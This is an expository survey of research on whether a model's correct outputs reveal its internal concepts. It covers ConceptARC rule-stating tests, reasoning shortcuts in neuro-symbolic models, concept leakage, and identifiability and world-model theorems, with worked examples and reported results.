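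Odouard and Mitchell tested two networks that scored each option separately and so could not use this trick. One solved 73 per cent of ordinary test puzzles and the other 89 per cent. On 210 new puzzles about sameness, the scores fell to 49 and 62 per cent, and on 80 about progression, to 44 and 68 per cent. For example, both networks could solve a sameness puzzle in which the colour stayed constant along each row, but not one in which the inner and outer figures always had the same shape. The researchers believed the new puzzles would be fairly easy for people but had not yet tested this, and present the work as an illustration of the method.

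They then helped build a larger set. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) applies the method to grid puzzles, with ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle. People got 91 per cent of the test grids right and GPT-4 got 25 per cent, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

Three grids per puzzle is not many. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, along with three worked examples per puzzle. All the models tested had public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one test grid right in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17 per cent. With one grid per puzzle, it would have scored about 63 per cent, and a tester could not have known which successes would hold on the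 other nine grids.

Three examples may be enough for human reviewers to identify a puzzle's rule because they have expectations about which rules are natural. A network without those expectations has to exclude more candidates, so it needs more examples. With three examples per puzzle, a small network trained only on these puzzles solved all ten grids for 2 per cent of them, and with 24 examples, for 58.3 per cent. The puzzles themselves don't seem to be the main problem. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and for 68.88 per cent of them, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

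### Right answers from unintended rules

When a model gets a grid right, we can also ask it what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, had o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the 480 ConceptARC test grids and state each rule in words. The team sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

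With grids written as numbers and access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people at the first attempt. But about 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The figure was also about 27 per cent for Gemini and about 19 per cent for Claude.

In two puzzles, colours are coded as arbitrary numbers. In the first, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was instead to find the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. In the second puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule also fitted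 every example, but it gave the wrong answer.

People almost never think of such rules, so an examiner would see no need to exclude them. One objection is that people saw pictures while the models saw numbers. Which rules seem simple depends on how the input is coded, as with "round" and "bloll", and people shown the numbers might also have noticed patterns in them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers have cited high scores on this same numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction. This is a fair response to those claims, but it doesn't establish whether the unintended rules come from the models or the format.

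The percentages should be treated as approximate for other reasons too. The experimenters could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with right answers. On a sample of rules, pairs of annotators agreed 84.8 per cent of the time. When each model solved 48 test grids three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases.

Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When the researchers gave the models pictures, o3 produced the right grid 29.2 per cent of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0 per cent of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, so they could state the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

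All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. In over 90 per cent of the cases the team checked, the grid matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. That makes the rules useful evidence, but they are still outputs and may not describe how the model produced the grid. In that puzzle, Claude's rule about rare values and the intended rule about the middle colour give the same grid, so a match between rule and grid can't show which rule the model used.

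## Right outputs computed from wrong internal concepts

A language model doesn't necessarily compute its answer from the rule it writes down. Developers can make the output depend on stated concepts by building a model in two stages. The first stage turns the input into a short list of named concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and the second computes the output from that list alone. Anyone can then look up which concepts the model found in an input. But the developers chose the names, and the outputs can be right even if the variable called "pedestrian" tracks something else.

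### Models with named concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model*, both stages are learned, and the second is often a weighted sum of the concepts. The training data usually include the right concepts for each input as well as the right output. In a *neuro-symbolic model*, a network learns to recognise the concepts, and fixed rules written by people, such as traffic laws, determine the output from them. Here the training data usually include only the right outputs.

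If a two-stage model's output depends on the input only through ten yes-or-no concepts, a tester can check the second stage completely with 2^10 = 1,024 cases, however many possible inputs there are. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, argue that this works only if the model's "red" applies to the same objects as the user's "red". They call this match a sound translation, and right outputs may not be enough to establish it.

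### Reasoning shortcuts

Consider a neuro-symbolic model that sees images of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. Its developers supply the rule of addition and label each pair of images with the sum, but not with the digits. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, gives each possible pair of digits c a probability and adds up the probabilities of the pairs that produce the right label y:

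P(y | images) = sum of P(c | images) over all pairs c whose sum is y

Training raises this total. If the label is 10, nine pairs contribute to it, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The total is the same whether the probability goes to the right pair or to any of the other eight.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that does as well as possible on the final labels but whose concepts don't have the intended meanings. In the paper's example, a car has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A model that classifies every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should. But if developers reuse its concepts in an ambulance, which doesn't have to stop for red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians either.

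Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agents' mistake. The car, however, can make the right decision to stop or go on every possible input even when its internal concepts are wrong, so further tests of those decisions would not reveal the problem. Networks without named concepts may do something similar. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a single filter in an image network could learn to detect both red lights and pedestrians without distinguishing them.

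### Counting the meanings that fit

Marconato and colleagues show how to count the reasoning shortcuts for a given task. Let g be the true concepts in an input, β(g) the label that the rules assign to them, and α a map from the true concepts to the ones the model reports. The model gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

They prove that the number of solutions equals the number of maps α that satisfy this condition. One of these maps is the identity, under which the model predicts every concept correctly. All the others are reasoning shortcuts.

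The maps that give the right labels are easy to count if every combination occurs in training and the network could learn any map. Each combination can be mapped to itself or to any other with the same label, so a label with n combinations allows n^n maps. The total is the product of these numbers over all the labels. For the car, "go" has one combination (no red light, no pedestrian) and "stop" has three, so there are 1^1 × 3^3 = 27 maps.

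Suppose the input is a pair of binary digits and the label is their parity, which is 0 if the digits are equal and 1 if they differ. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share one label, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the other. The model can report each pair as either pair with the same label, so 2^2 × 2^2 = 16 maps fit. One of the wrong maps reports (0, 0) for every equal pair and (0, 1) for every unequal pair. If the label is the sum instead, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a unique label, so the model has to report them correctly. Only (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a label, which leaves 1 × 2^2 × 1 = 4 maps.

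These counts assume that the network processes both images together. If the same network instead processes each image separately, it can read a digit in only four ways: correctly, flipped, always as 0, or always as 1. With parity, the last two fail because they make every pair look equal. Flipping both digits doesn't change whether they are equal, so both the correct and flipped readings remain. With sums, flipping also fails because 0 + 0 would come out as 2, so only the correct reading remains.

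So whether right answers guarantee right concepts depends on the task. A model that reads two digits from 0 to 9 separately and always gets their sum right must read each digit correctly, because two images of the same digit c have the sum 2c, which fixes how the model reads c. If the network reads the two digits together, about 4.7 × 10^78 maps from true to predicted digit pairs give the right sums. A model that always gets the parity of two binary digits right may have both digits wrong, since flipping both leaves the parity unchanged. Flipping three digits reverses the parity, so with three digits read separately, only the correct reading gives the right parity every time. If the network reads all three together, 4^4 × 4^4 = 65,536 maps give the right parity.

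The theorem assumes that the input determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine the label. It counts only maps that treat every handwritten 3 alike, so a network that maps neat and untidy 3s to different concepts could produce the right labels in ways the theorem doesn't count. Neither the theorem nor the count of surviving concepts on the balls and blocks shows which solution training is likely to produce.

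Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog and two systems that penalise a network during training for breaking the rules, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They trained each system on three-digit parity and on sums of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data, until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All the parity models had taken a reasoning shortcut, even though their input was the digits themselves and not pictures of them. Between 82.9 and 100 per cent of the addition models had also taken one, depending on the system. When the researchers made the models read each digit separately, none took a shortcut in either task.

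Developers can do this kind of check before training a model. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that counts the reasoning shortcuts a task allows, and a set of tasks known to have them.

### Ruling out the wrong maps

The usual remedies all work by reducing the number of maps that fit. For two binary digits, these are the numbers that remain:

| Remedy | Parity, read together | Parity, read separately | Sum, read together | Sum, read separately |
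|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Label the digits in one pair, (0, 1) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Train on parity and sum at once | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Require reconstruction of the input | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Labelled pair and reconstruction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. If the network reads binary digits separately, one labelled digit is enough in the parity case, because a model that must read an image of a 0 as 0 can't be flipping the digits, and the only other map that fits is the correct one. If the network looks at both digits together, labelling a pair determines only how it reads that pair, so without another remedy all four pairs need labels. Bortolotti and colleagues consider concept labels the only general and certain protection, but note that such labels are seldom available.

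Reading concepts separately needs no extra labels, but it isn't enough when the training data leave out some combinations. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, the model again adds two handwritten digits, but training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the digits in each pair are both even or both odd. The even pairs give four equations: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the model reads 6 as t, it can still get these sums right by reading 0 as 6 − t, 2 as 8 − t, 4 as 10 − t and 8 as t + 2. These are all digits when t is between 1 and 6, so there are six ways to read the even digits. There are also six ways to read the odd digits, which makes 36 maps in total. (Marconato and colleagues give 49, but only 36 satisfy the equations.) One of the 36 maps every even digit to an odd one and every odd digit to an even one. A model using this map gets all the training sums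 right, but it reads 0 as 5 and 1 as 6, so it would add 0 and 1 and get 11.

Labelling the 4s and the 9s should solve this. If the model reads 4 correctly, t must be 6, which determines all the even digits. Reading 9 correctly determines the odd ones. The experimental results fit this prediction less neatly. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of each kind of case that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Each cell lists the score for the sums first, then the score for the digits.

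| Remedy, with digits read separately | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels, and a reward for using all digits equally | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

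Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on the sums both when nearly all the digits were wrong and when nearly all were right. By the counting theorem, labels for 4 and 9 leave only one perfect solution, but training doesn't have to find it. In the runs in the table, training evidently produced solutions that fitted the sums well and the digit labels badly.

Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues tried this with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. If the task is addition, the model can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, which gets every sum right and every digit wrong. All three systems trained on addition alone scored about zero on the digits. If the task is multiplication, the model can read 2 as any digit, because its product with 0 is still 0. Models that had to give both the sum and the product scored between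 98.3 and 99.8 on the digits. A second task requires extra labels, and it helps only if it rules out a wrong reading that the first allows. Adding the question "are the digits equal?" to the parity task would not help, because it is the same question with the answers reversed.

Reconstruction requires the model to redraw its input from the concepts and a separate record of the handwriting style. The model then can't output the same digits for two different pairs, which reduces the 16 parity maps to four. It can still flip both digits, because flipping loses no information. Swapping the even and odd digits loses no information either, so, as expected, reconstruction alone did not improve the digit results in the table. The method also assumes that the style record doesn't include which digit was written. If it does, the model can redraw the image whatever the concepts are.

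Real images make this harder, because one photograph of a street contains many concepts that can't easily be separated. In BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, a model has to decide which of four actions are possible, using 21 yes-or-no concepts such as whether there is an obstacle. The rules for moving forward and stopping are enough to allow about 10^691 maps. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog only on the actions, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. With concept labels, it scored 68.2 on actions and 60.5 on concepts. Both models are too inaccurate to meet the strict definition of a reasoning shortcut, but the one that scored higher on actions scored much lower on concepts. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when the rules needed them to be present.

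### One labelled example per concept

Recent work tries to get more out of a few concept labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from a network that turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. A labelled image of each concept supplies a reference point, or *prototype*, and the model gives a new image a higher probability of belonging to a concept the nearer it lies to that concept's prototype:

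P(c | image) ∝ exp(−distance²)

where the distance is between the image's point and the prototype of c. When the rules call for a correction, training therefore moves an image mainly in relation to the prototypes it already resembles. A labelled 4 then influences how the model reads every unlabelled image that looks like it.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that, under certain conditions, one labelled image per concept rules out as many maps as labelling every image would. The main condition is that all images of the same digit lie closest to the same prototype. This premise about what the network can learn is plausible for handwritten digits, since most 4s look alike, but less plausible for a concept like "obstacle", which covers things that look nothing like each other.

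Their results follow that pattern. In MNIST-EvenOdd, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's F1 score on the digits from 4 to 96. Ordinary pretraining on the same labelled images, with more than 150 altered copies, reached only 55. In a task about the shapes and colours of simple figures, the score rose from 25 to 94. But it fell to 65 when one class had no labelled example, and to 42 when two had none. On the dashcam images, the score on the concepts rose only from 8 to 16, with 126 labelled images. (DeepProbLog's starting score was also far below the 39.4 in the earlier study, so the two set-ups must differ.)

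Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) later repeated part of this work in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, running the prototype method with Semantic Loss ten times on MNIST-EvenOdd. It classified 85 per cent of digits correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, because some runs still learned shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98 per cent, with a standard deviation of one point. Their successors' own method lists combinations of concepts that fit the label, ranks them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the highest-ranked. It averaged 96 per cent, with a standard deviation of six points.

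Galván-López and colleagues also used small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits from 1 to 4. The model has to classify each board as valid or invalid, where a valid board has no repeated digit in any row, column or block. Swapping all the 1s and 2s on a valid board leaves it valid. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rename the digits without changing whether a board is valid, so 24 maps fit even if the network processes each square separately. An earlier method without prototypes classified 76 per cent of boards correctly but only 32 per cent of digits, compared with an average of 25 per cent if the digits were renamed at random. With prototypes, the new method got 90 per cent of boards and 99 per cent of digits right.

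### Concepts that carry extra information

Training a model to match concept labels doesn't stop its concept values from carrying other information. Concept bottleneck models often pass a number between 0 and 1 for each concept to their second stage, instead of a yes or no. Suppose such a model has a single concept, "round", and has to pick out red balls. It could give "round" a value of 0.9 for red balls, 0.8 for blue balls and 0.2 for blocks. If values above 0.5 count as a yes, "round" is right for every object, but the second stage can still pick out the red balls by looking for values above 0.85.

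This is *concept leakage*. The variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for. The outputs and the named concept are both right, but a user reading the list of concepts would conclude that the model didn't use colour. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the model misclassifies a blue ball as a block and a user changes "round" from 0.2 to 1, the second stage will classify the ball as red.

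Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, avoid this by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. This keeps information about the colour in the example from reaching the second stage, but it also discards legitimate information about how sure the model is.

Some designs openly give the second stage extra information through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. On photographs of celebrities' faces, two such models had lower concept accuracy than an ordinary concept bottleneck model (76.3 and 76.8 per cent, against 81.3) but slightly higher accuracy on the final task (84.7 and 84.8 per cent, against 84.0). Good outputs from a model with a side channel are weak evidence about its concepts, because the outputs may not depend much on them.

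The version of Semantic Loss in the MNIST-EvenOdd experiments may have had a similar weakness. Its second stage was a learned layer that took unrounded digit scores as input. The model scored above 99 on the sums whether it scored 0.1 or 47.2 on the digits, and Marconato and colleagues attribute these steady results to the extra layer. They didn't test for leakage, but the layer could have used any information in the digit scores, whatever digit each score was supposed to represent.

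### Concepts read from the wrong evidence

Even a concept that carries no extra information and matches all its labels can be the wrong one. Colamonaco and colleagues give the example of a variable called "has stripes" that responds instead to the background or to some other texture. Concept labels, like labels for the final output, cover finitely many images, so a model can match them all without having learned the intended concept. If every black-winged bird in the photographs also has an orange beak, and no other bird does, a detector of orange beaks will match every label for "black wings", and the model's outputs may all be right too.

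The risk is greatest when concepts tend to occur together, as they do in CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs with labelled features. A bird's species largely determines what its wings, beak and breast look like, so a model can predict one of these features from the others without using the part of the photograph that shows it.

Colamonaco and colleagues try to make the evidence for each concept visible. Their model cuts an image into parts, compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, and takes its concepts from the prototypes that match. Users can view each prototype as a picture, alongside the concepts the model associates with it. In effect, the model labels a part "red" if it looks like one of the pictures associated with red. The model also hides the rest of the image while it processes a part, so the background can influence the concepts only by affecting where the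 image is cut.

This makes some errors easy to find and correct. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled concepts in the coloured digits used for training, the model learned some bad prototypes, such as a picture of a 1 that it associated with "5". Correcting the prototypes' labels by hand raised concept accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent, and deleting the prototypes raised it from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent. On the original datasets, the model was about as accurate as ordinary concept bottleneck models on digits and birds, but its concept accuracy on faces was 78.5 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for the ordinary models. For the birds, the researchers treated each whole photograph as one part, so nothing stopped the model from using cues from the background or the wrong part of the bird.

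Looking at the prototypes also doesn't reveal what makes an object match one. The network learned its measure of similarity from the same images and labels, and a user can inspect only finitely many prototypes. If one prototype is a picture of a large red ball, a new object may match it by being large, red or round, and the picture alone doesn't show which.

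## When behaviour does fix what is inside

Reasoning shortcuts let a model give right outputs from wrong internal concepts, but under some conditions a model's behaviour does determine part of its internal state. Every result that shows this relies on an assumption, usually about how the model is built or how well it performs, and models that behave the same can still differ internally in some ways. It can be hard to decide which of those differences matter, even for small networks that do arithmetic.

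### Clocks and pizzas

To add modulo 59, we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, so a tester can try them all. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on this task. Some got every answer right but seemed to use different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle. The *clock* algorithm adds their angles, much as we add three hours to 10 o'clock and get 1 o'clock. If the network has the coordinates of each point, this requires multiplication:

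cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

The *pizza* algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line that passes through the centre and halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 6 and 7 lie on the same line. All three pairs add up to 1 on the dial, so the line gives the answer. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the pairs add up to 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

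Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart partly by the scores a network gives each possible answer before it picks the highest. In a pizza network, the right answer should score higher when the two inputs are close together on the circle, because their midpoint is then further from the centre. In a clock network, the distance should make no difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the distance matters less, one typical network scored 0.17 and another 0.85. Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its attention, the mechanism that decides how much weight to give each part of the input. Networks with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

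In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but the networks do something similar. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its own circle, and several groups combined single out one number. When the researchers replaced the neurons with simple waves fitted to them, most networks stayed accurate.

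A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), finds that in the first layer after attention, clock networks arrange the input pairs in the same flat disc as pizza networks do. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The paper concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of blended together, formed a torus in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so the paper counts both shapes as the same family.

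The shared disc is good evidence that clock and pizza networks are more alike than they first seemed. Whether they use the same algorithm is harder to judge, because a sufficiently abstract description fits almost any procedure that gets the right answer. Unlike the disc, the torus records which number came first. That difference matters to someone who wants to edit the network, though not to someone who only wants to know how it narrows down the answer.

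### Equal probabilities

One solution is to state in advance which differences don't count. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, did this for a large family of models that includes most language models. Such a model turns an input x into a list of M numbers, its final activations f(x). It also has a list of M weights g(y) for each possible answer y. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the answer's score, f(x)·g(y), and the scores determine the probabilities:

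P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all answers y′)

Suppose two models of this form give the same probability to every answer on every input. Roeder and colleagues prove that, under one further condition, a single invertible matrix A converts one model's final activations into the other's on every input.

The proof compares two answers, y₁ and y₂. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

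ln [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂))

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Repeating this for M pairs of answers gives M linear equations, which is enough to solve for one model's M activations in terms of the other's. The weights don't depend on x, so the same solution works for every input.

For example, two models with M = 2 and three answers might both give those answers probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 on some input. If the first model's weights for the three answers are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activations must be ln 2 and ln 4, or about 0.69 and 1.39. If the second model's weights are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), its activations must be about 0.35 and 1.04. On this and every other input, the second model's first activation is half the first model's first activation, and its second activation is the first model's second activation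 minus half the first model's first activation.

The theorem also requires *diversity*, which means that the M equations are independent in both models. This takes at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models usually meet this condition easily. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 fragments of text and has far fewer final activations. A yes-or-no classifier with more than one final activation doesn't meet it. The main networks in the clock and pizza experiments don't meet it either, because they had 59 possible answers and a width of 128. Their output scores also differed even when their answers were the same, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the finding that they worked differently.

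When its conditions hold, the theorem implies that if a weighted sum of one model's final activations shows whether there is a pedestrian in the picture, some weighted sum of the other model's does too. Single neurons need not correspond, because the map between the two models' activations can mix them.

But the theorem covers only the last layer before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer was much more similar across models than three earlier layers were. The theorem also compares two models with each other, and both may have the wrong concept. To conclude that one has the intended concept, a developer would already need to know that the other does. And the theorem assumes more than full agreement on answers, since the models' probabilities must match too.

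### Nearly equal probabilities

No test can establish that two models' probabilities are exactly equal on all inputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' probabilities can be nearly equal, by the usual measure of closeness, without guaranteeing that their internal representations are similar.

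The construction can be illustrated with two models with M = 2 that sort photographs into cats, dogs, cars and trucks. The first places the four kinds at the points of a compass, clockwise in that order, and the second uses the order cat, car, dog, truck. In both models, each answer's weights point in the same direction as the activations for that kind of photograph. If the activations have length 1 and the weights have length 10, the right answer scores 10, its neighbours score 0 and the opposite answer scores −10. Both models then give the right answer a probability above 99.99 per cent. Their outputs differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01 per cent, and longer weights can make that remainder as small as we like without changing the activations.

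The two models' outputs are almost identical, but no linear map converts one model's arrangement into the other's. A linear map keeps opposite points opposite, and cats are opposite cars in the first model but opposite dogs in the second. This matters for a concept like "animal", because a straight line separates cats and dogs from cars and trucks in the first model but not in the second.

The theorem therefore relies on small differences between very unlikely answers, which a test that counts right answers does not measure. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar activations in image classifiers that performed about equally well, apparently for a similar reason. They propose a stricter measure of closeness, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar final activations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer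 to each other by this measure, which is mildly encouraging for large models.

### What a competent agent's choices reveal

Another theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), starts from how well an agent can choose actions to achieve the goals it is given. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal can be a chain of up to n steps, or a choice between several chains. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

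In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both be met, and its choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds with probability 0.7, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to estimate it. The robot can either press a left button and then aim to succeed in at most six of ten grips, or press a right button and then aim to succeed in more than six. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, so a perfect agent presses the right button. If the observer raises the cutoff from six to seven, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and the agent presses the left button. From these two choices, the observer can work out that the grip's success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

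The agent doesn't have to be perfect. With δ = 0.2 it still has to make both choices correctly, because the wrong button would give it only 54 per cent of the best possible chance in the first case and 62 per cent in the second. With δ = 0.5 either mistake would be permissible, and the observer would need goals with more grips. In general, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

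For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.07. For a one-in-a-thousand event, it is 0.005, or five times the probability. So a competent agent can be badly wrong about rare events, which is where a developer may most need it to be right.

The argument requires long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing useful about the probabilities if it only pursues goals for the next step. For example, if a firm grip works better than a light one, the agent will choose the firm grip whether the success rates are 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.1. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these assumptions.

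The taxi-route models that Vafa and colleagues tested gave good directions without a coherent map. The one trained on shortest routes isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it coped badly with detours and so wasn't competent in the sense the theorem requires.

It is less clear what the theorem establishes about the inside of the agent. Someone could build the robot as a table that lists the right button for each goal, like the calculator that stores its answers on a chip. The observer could still work out the grip's success rate of 0.7 from the robot's choices, even though the table would not contain that number and no part of the robot would calculate it. Richens and colleagues claim that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. That is true of the table as well, so the claim is weaker than saying that the agent has a matching model inside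 it.

One reply is that no real agent could store such a table. With only ten states and four actions, there are about 10^125 ways to specify a chain of ten steps, so a network that handled them all would presumably have to calculate its choices from something like the probabilities. This is plausible, but it assumes that the network is too small to store the table. The proof only requires the agent to be competent at n well-chosen goals, which a small table could cover. Finding a variable inside the network that holds the success rate and drives the choice requires experiments on the network's activations.

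The theorem also assumes that the list of states is given. If one of the states is "a pedestrian is in the road", an agent competent at goals involving that state must already tell pedestrians from other things well enough to pursue those goals. Assuming the agent is competent therefore assumes much of the answer to whether it has the right concept of a pedestrian.

### Variables that translate between models

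The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell approach the problem without assuming a shared list of states. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variable can be translated into the other's. Their answer relies on what they call *natural latents*. In the simplest case, the observations come in two parts, and a hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

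- Mediation: once we know the variable, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from either part alone.

For example, if two photographs of the same object, taken in different rooms, have nothing in common except the object's shape, then the shape is a natural latent. This is because we can read the shape from either photograph, and once we know it, the first photograph doesn't help us predict the second.

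Suppose one agent has a variable R that satisfies redundancy, and the other has a variable M that satisfies mediation. Then M determines R. Because R is redundant, it can be read from either photograph alone. Given M, the two photographs are independent, so the two readings of R are independent too. But the readings are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so R is fixed once M is fixed. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so if both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

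The argument also holds when the two readings sometimes differ. If they differ 1 per cent of the time, someone who knows M can guess the first reading with an error rate of at most 1 per cent. The result is therefore more robust than exact linear identifiability, and it doesn't require the two agents to have the same architecture.

These conditions don't guarantee that the shape is easy to extract from the agent's variables. The first photograph satisfies mediation, because once we have it we can learn nothing more about it from the second. An agent whose only variable was a copy of the first photograph would therefore meet the condition. The theorem would guarantee only that the copy contains the shape, and extracting the shape might take a complicated calculation.

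Redundancy also doesn't always identify the concept that the developers meant. Suppose both photographs also show whether the object is large. Then "round" can be read from either one, but so can "bloll", the concept that covers large balls and small blocks. Any variable that satisfies mediation determines both concepts. The natural latent is now shape and size together, and the theorem gives no reason to divide it by "round" rather than "bloll". The theorem also applies to variables in an agent's probabilistic model, and finding such a variable in a network's activations is a separate problem.

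### Networks that match in accuracy

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether networks that perform equally well end up with the same internal state. He trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same images in the same order.

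In 16 of the 20 pairs, the networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points, but their activations differed. These pairs averaged 0.139 on a score where 0 means that the two measured layers match. In a separate run of five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared training steps, so longer training did not remove the difference.

These networks matched in accuracy, but the matched pairs gave different answers on about 3 per cent of images. After 10,000 steps, each network was wrong on about 1.5 per cent of images on average and the two disagreed on 2.74 per cent, so their mistakes hardly overlapped. The linear identifiability theorem therefore doesn't apply. It wouldn't have applied even with equal outputs, because the last hidden layer had 128 units and there were only ten answers. Rotating the activations doesn't change the similarity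 measure, but some other invertible linear maps do, so two networks that are equivalent under the theorem could still score above 0.

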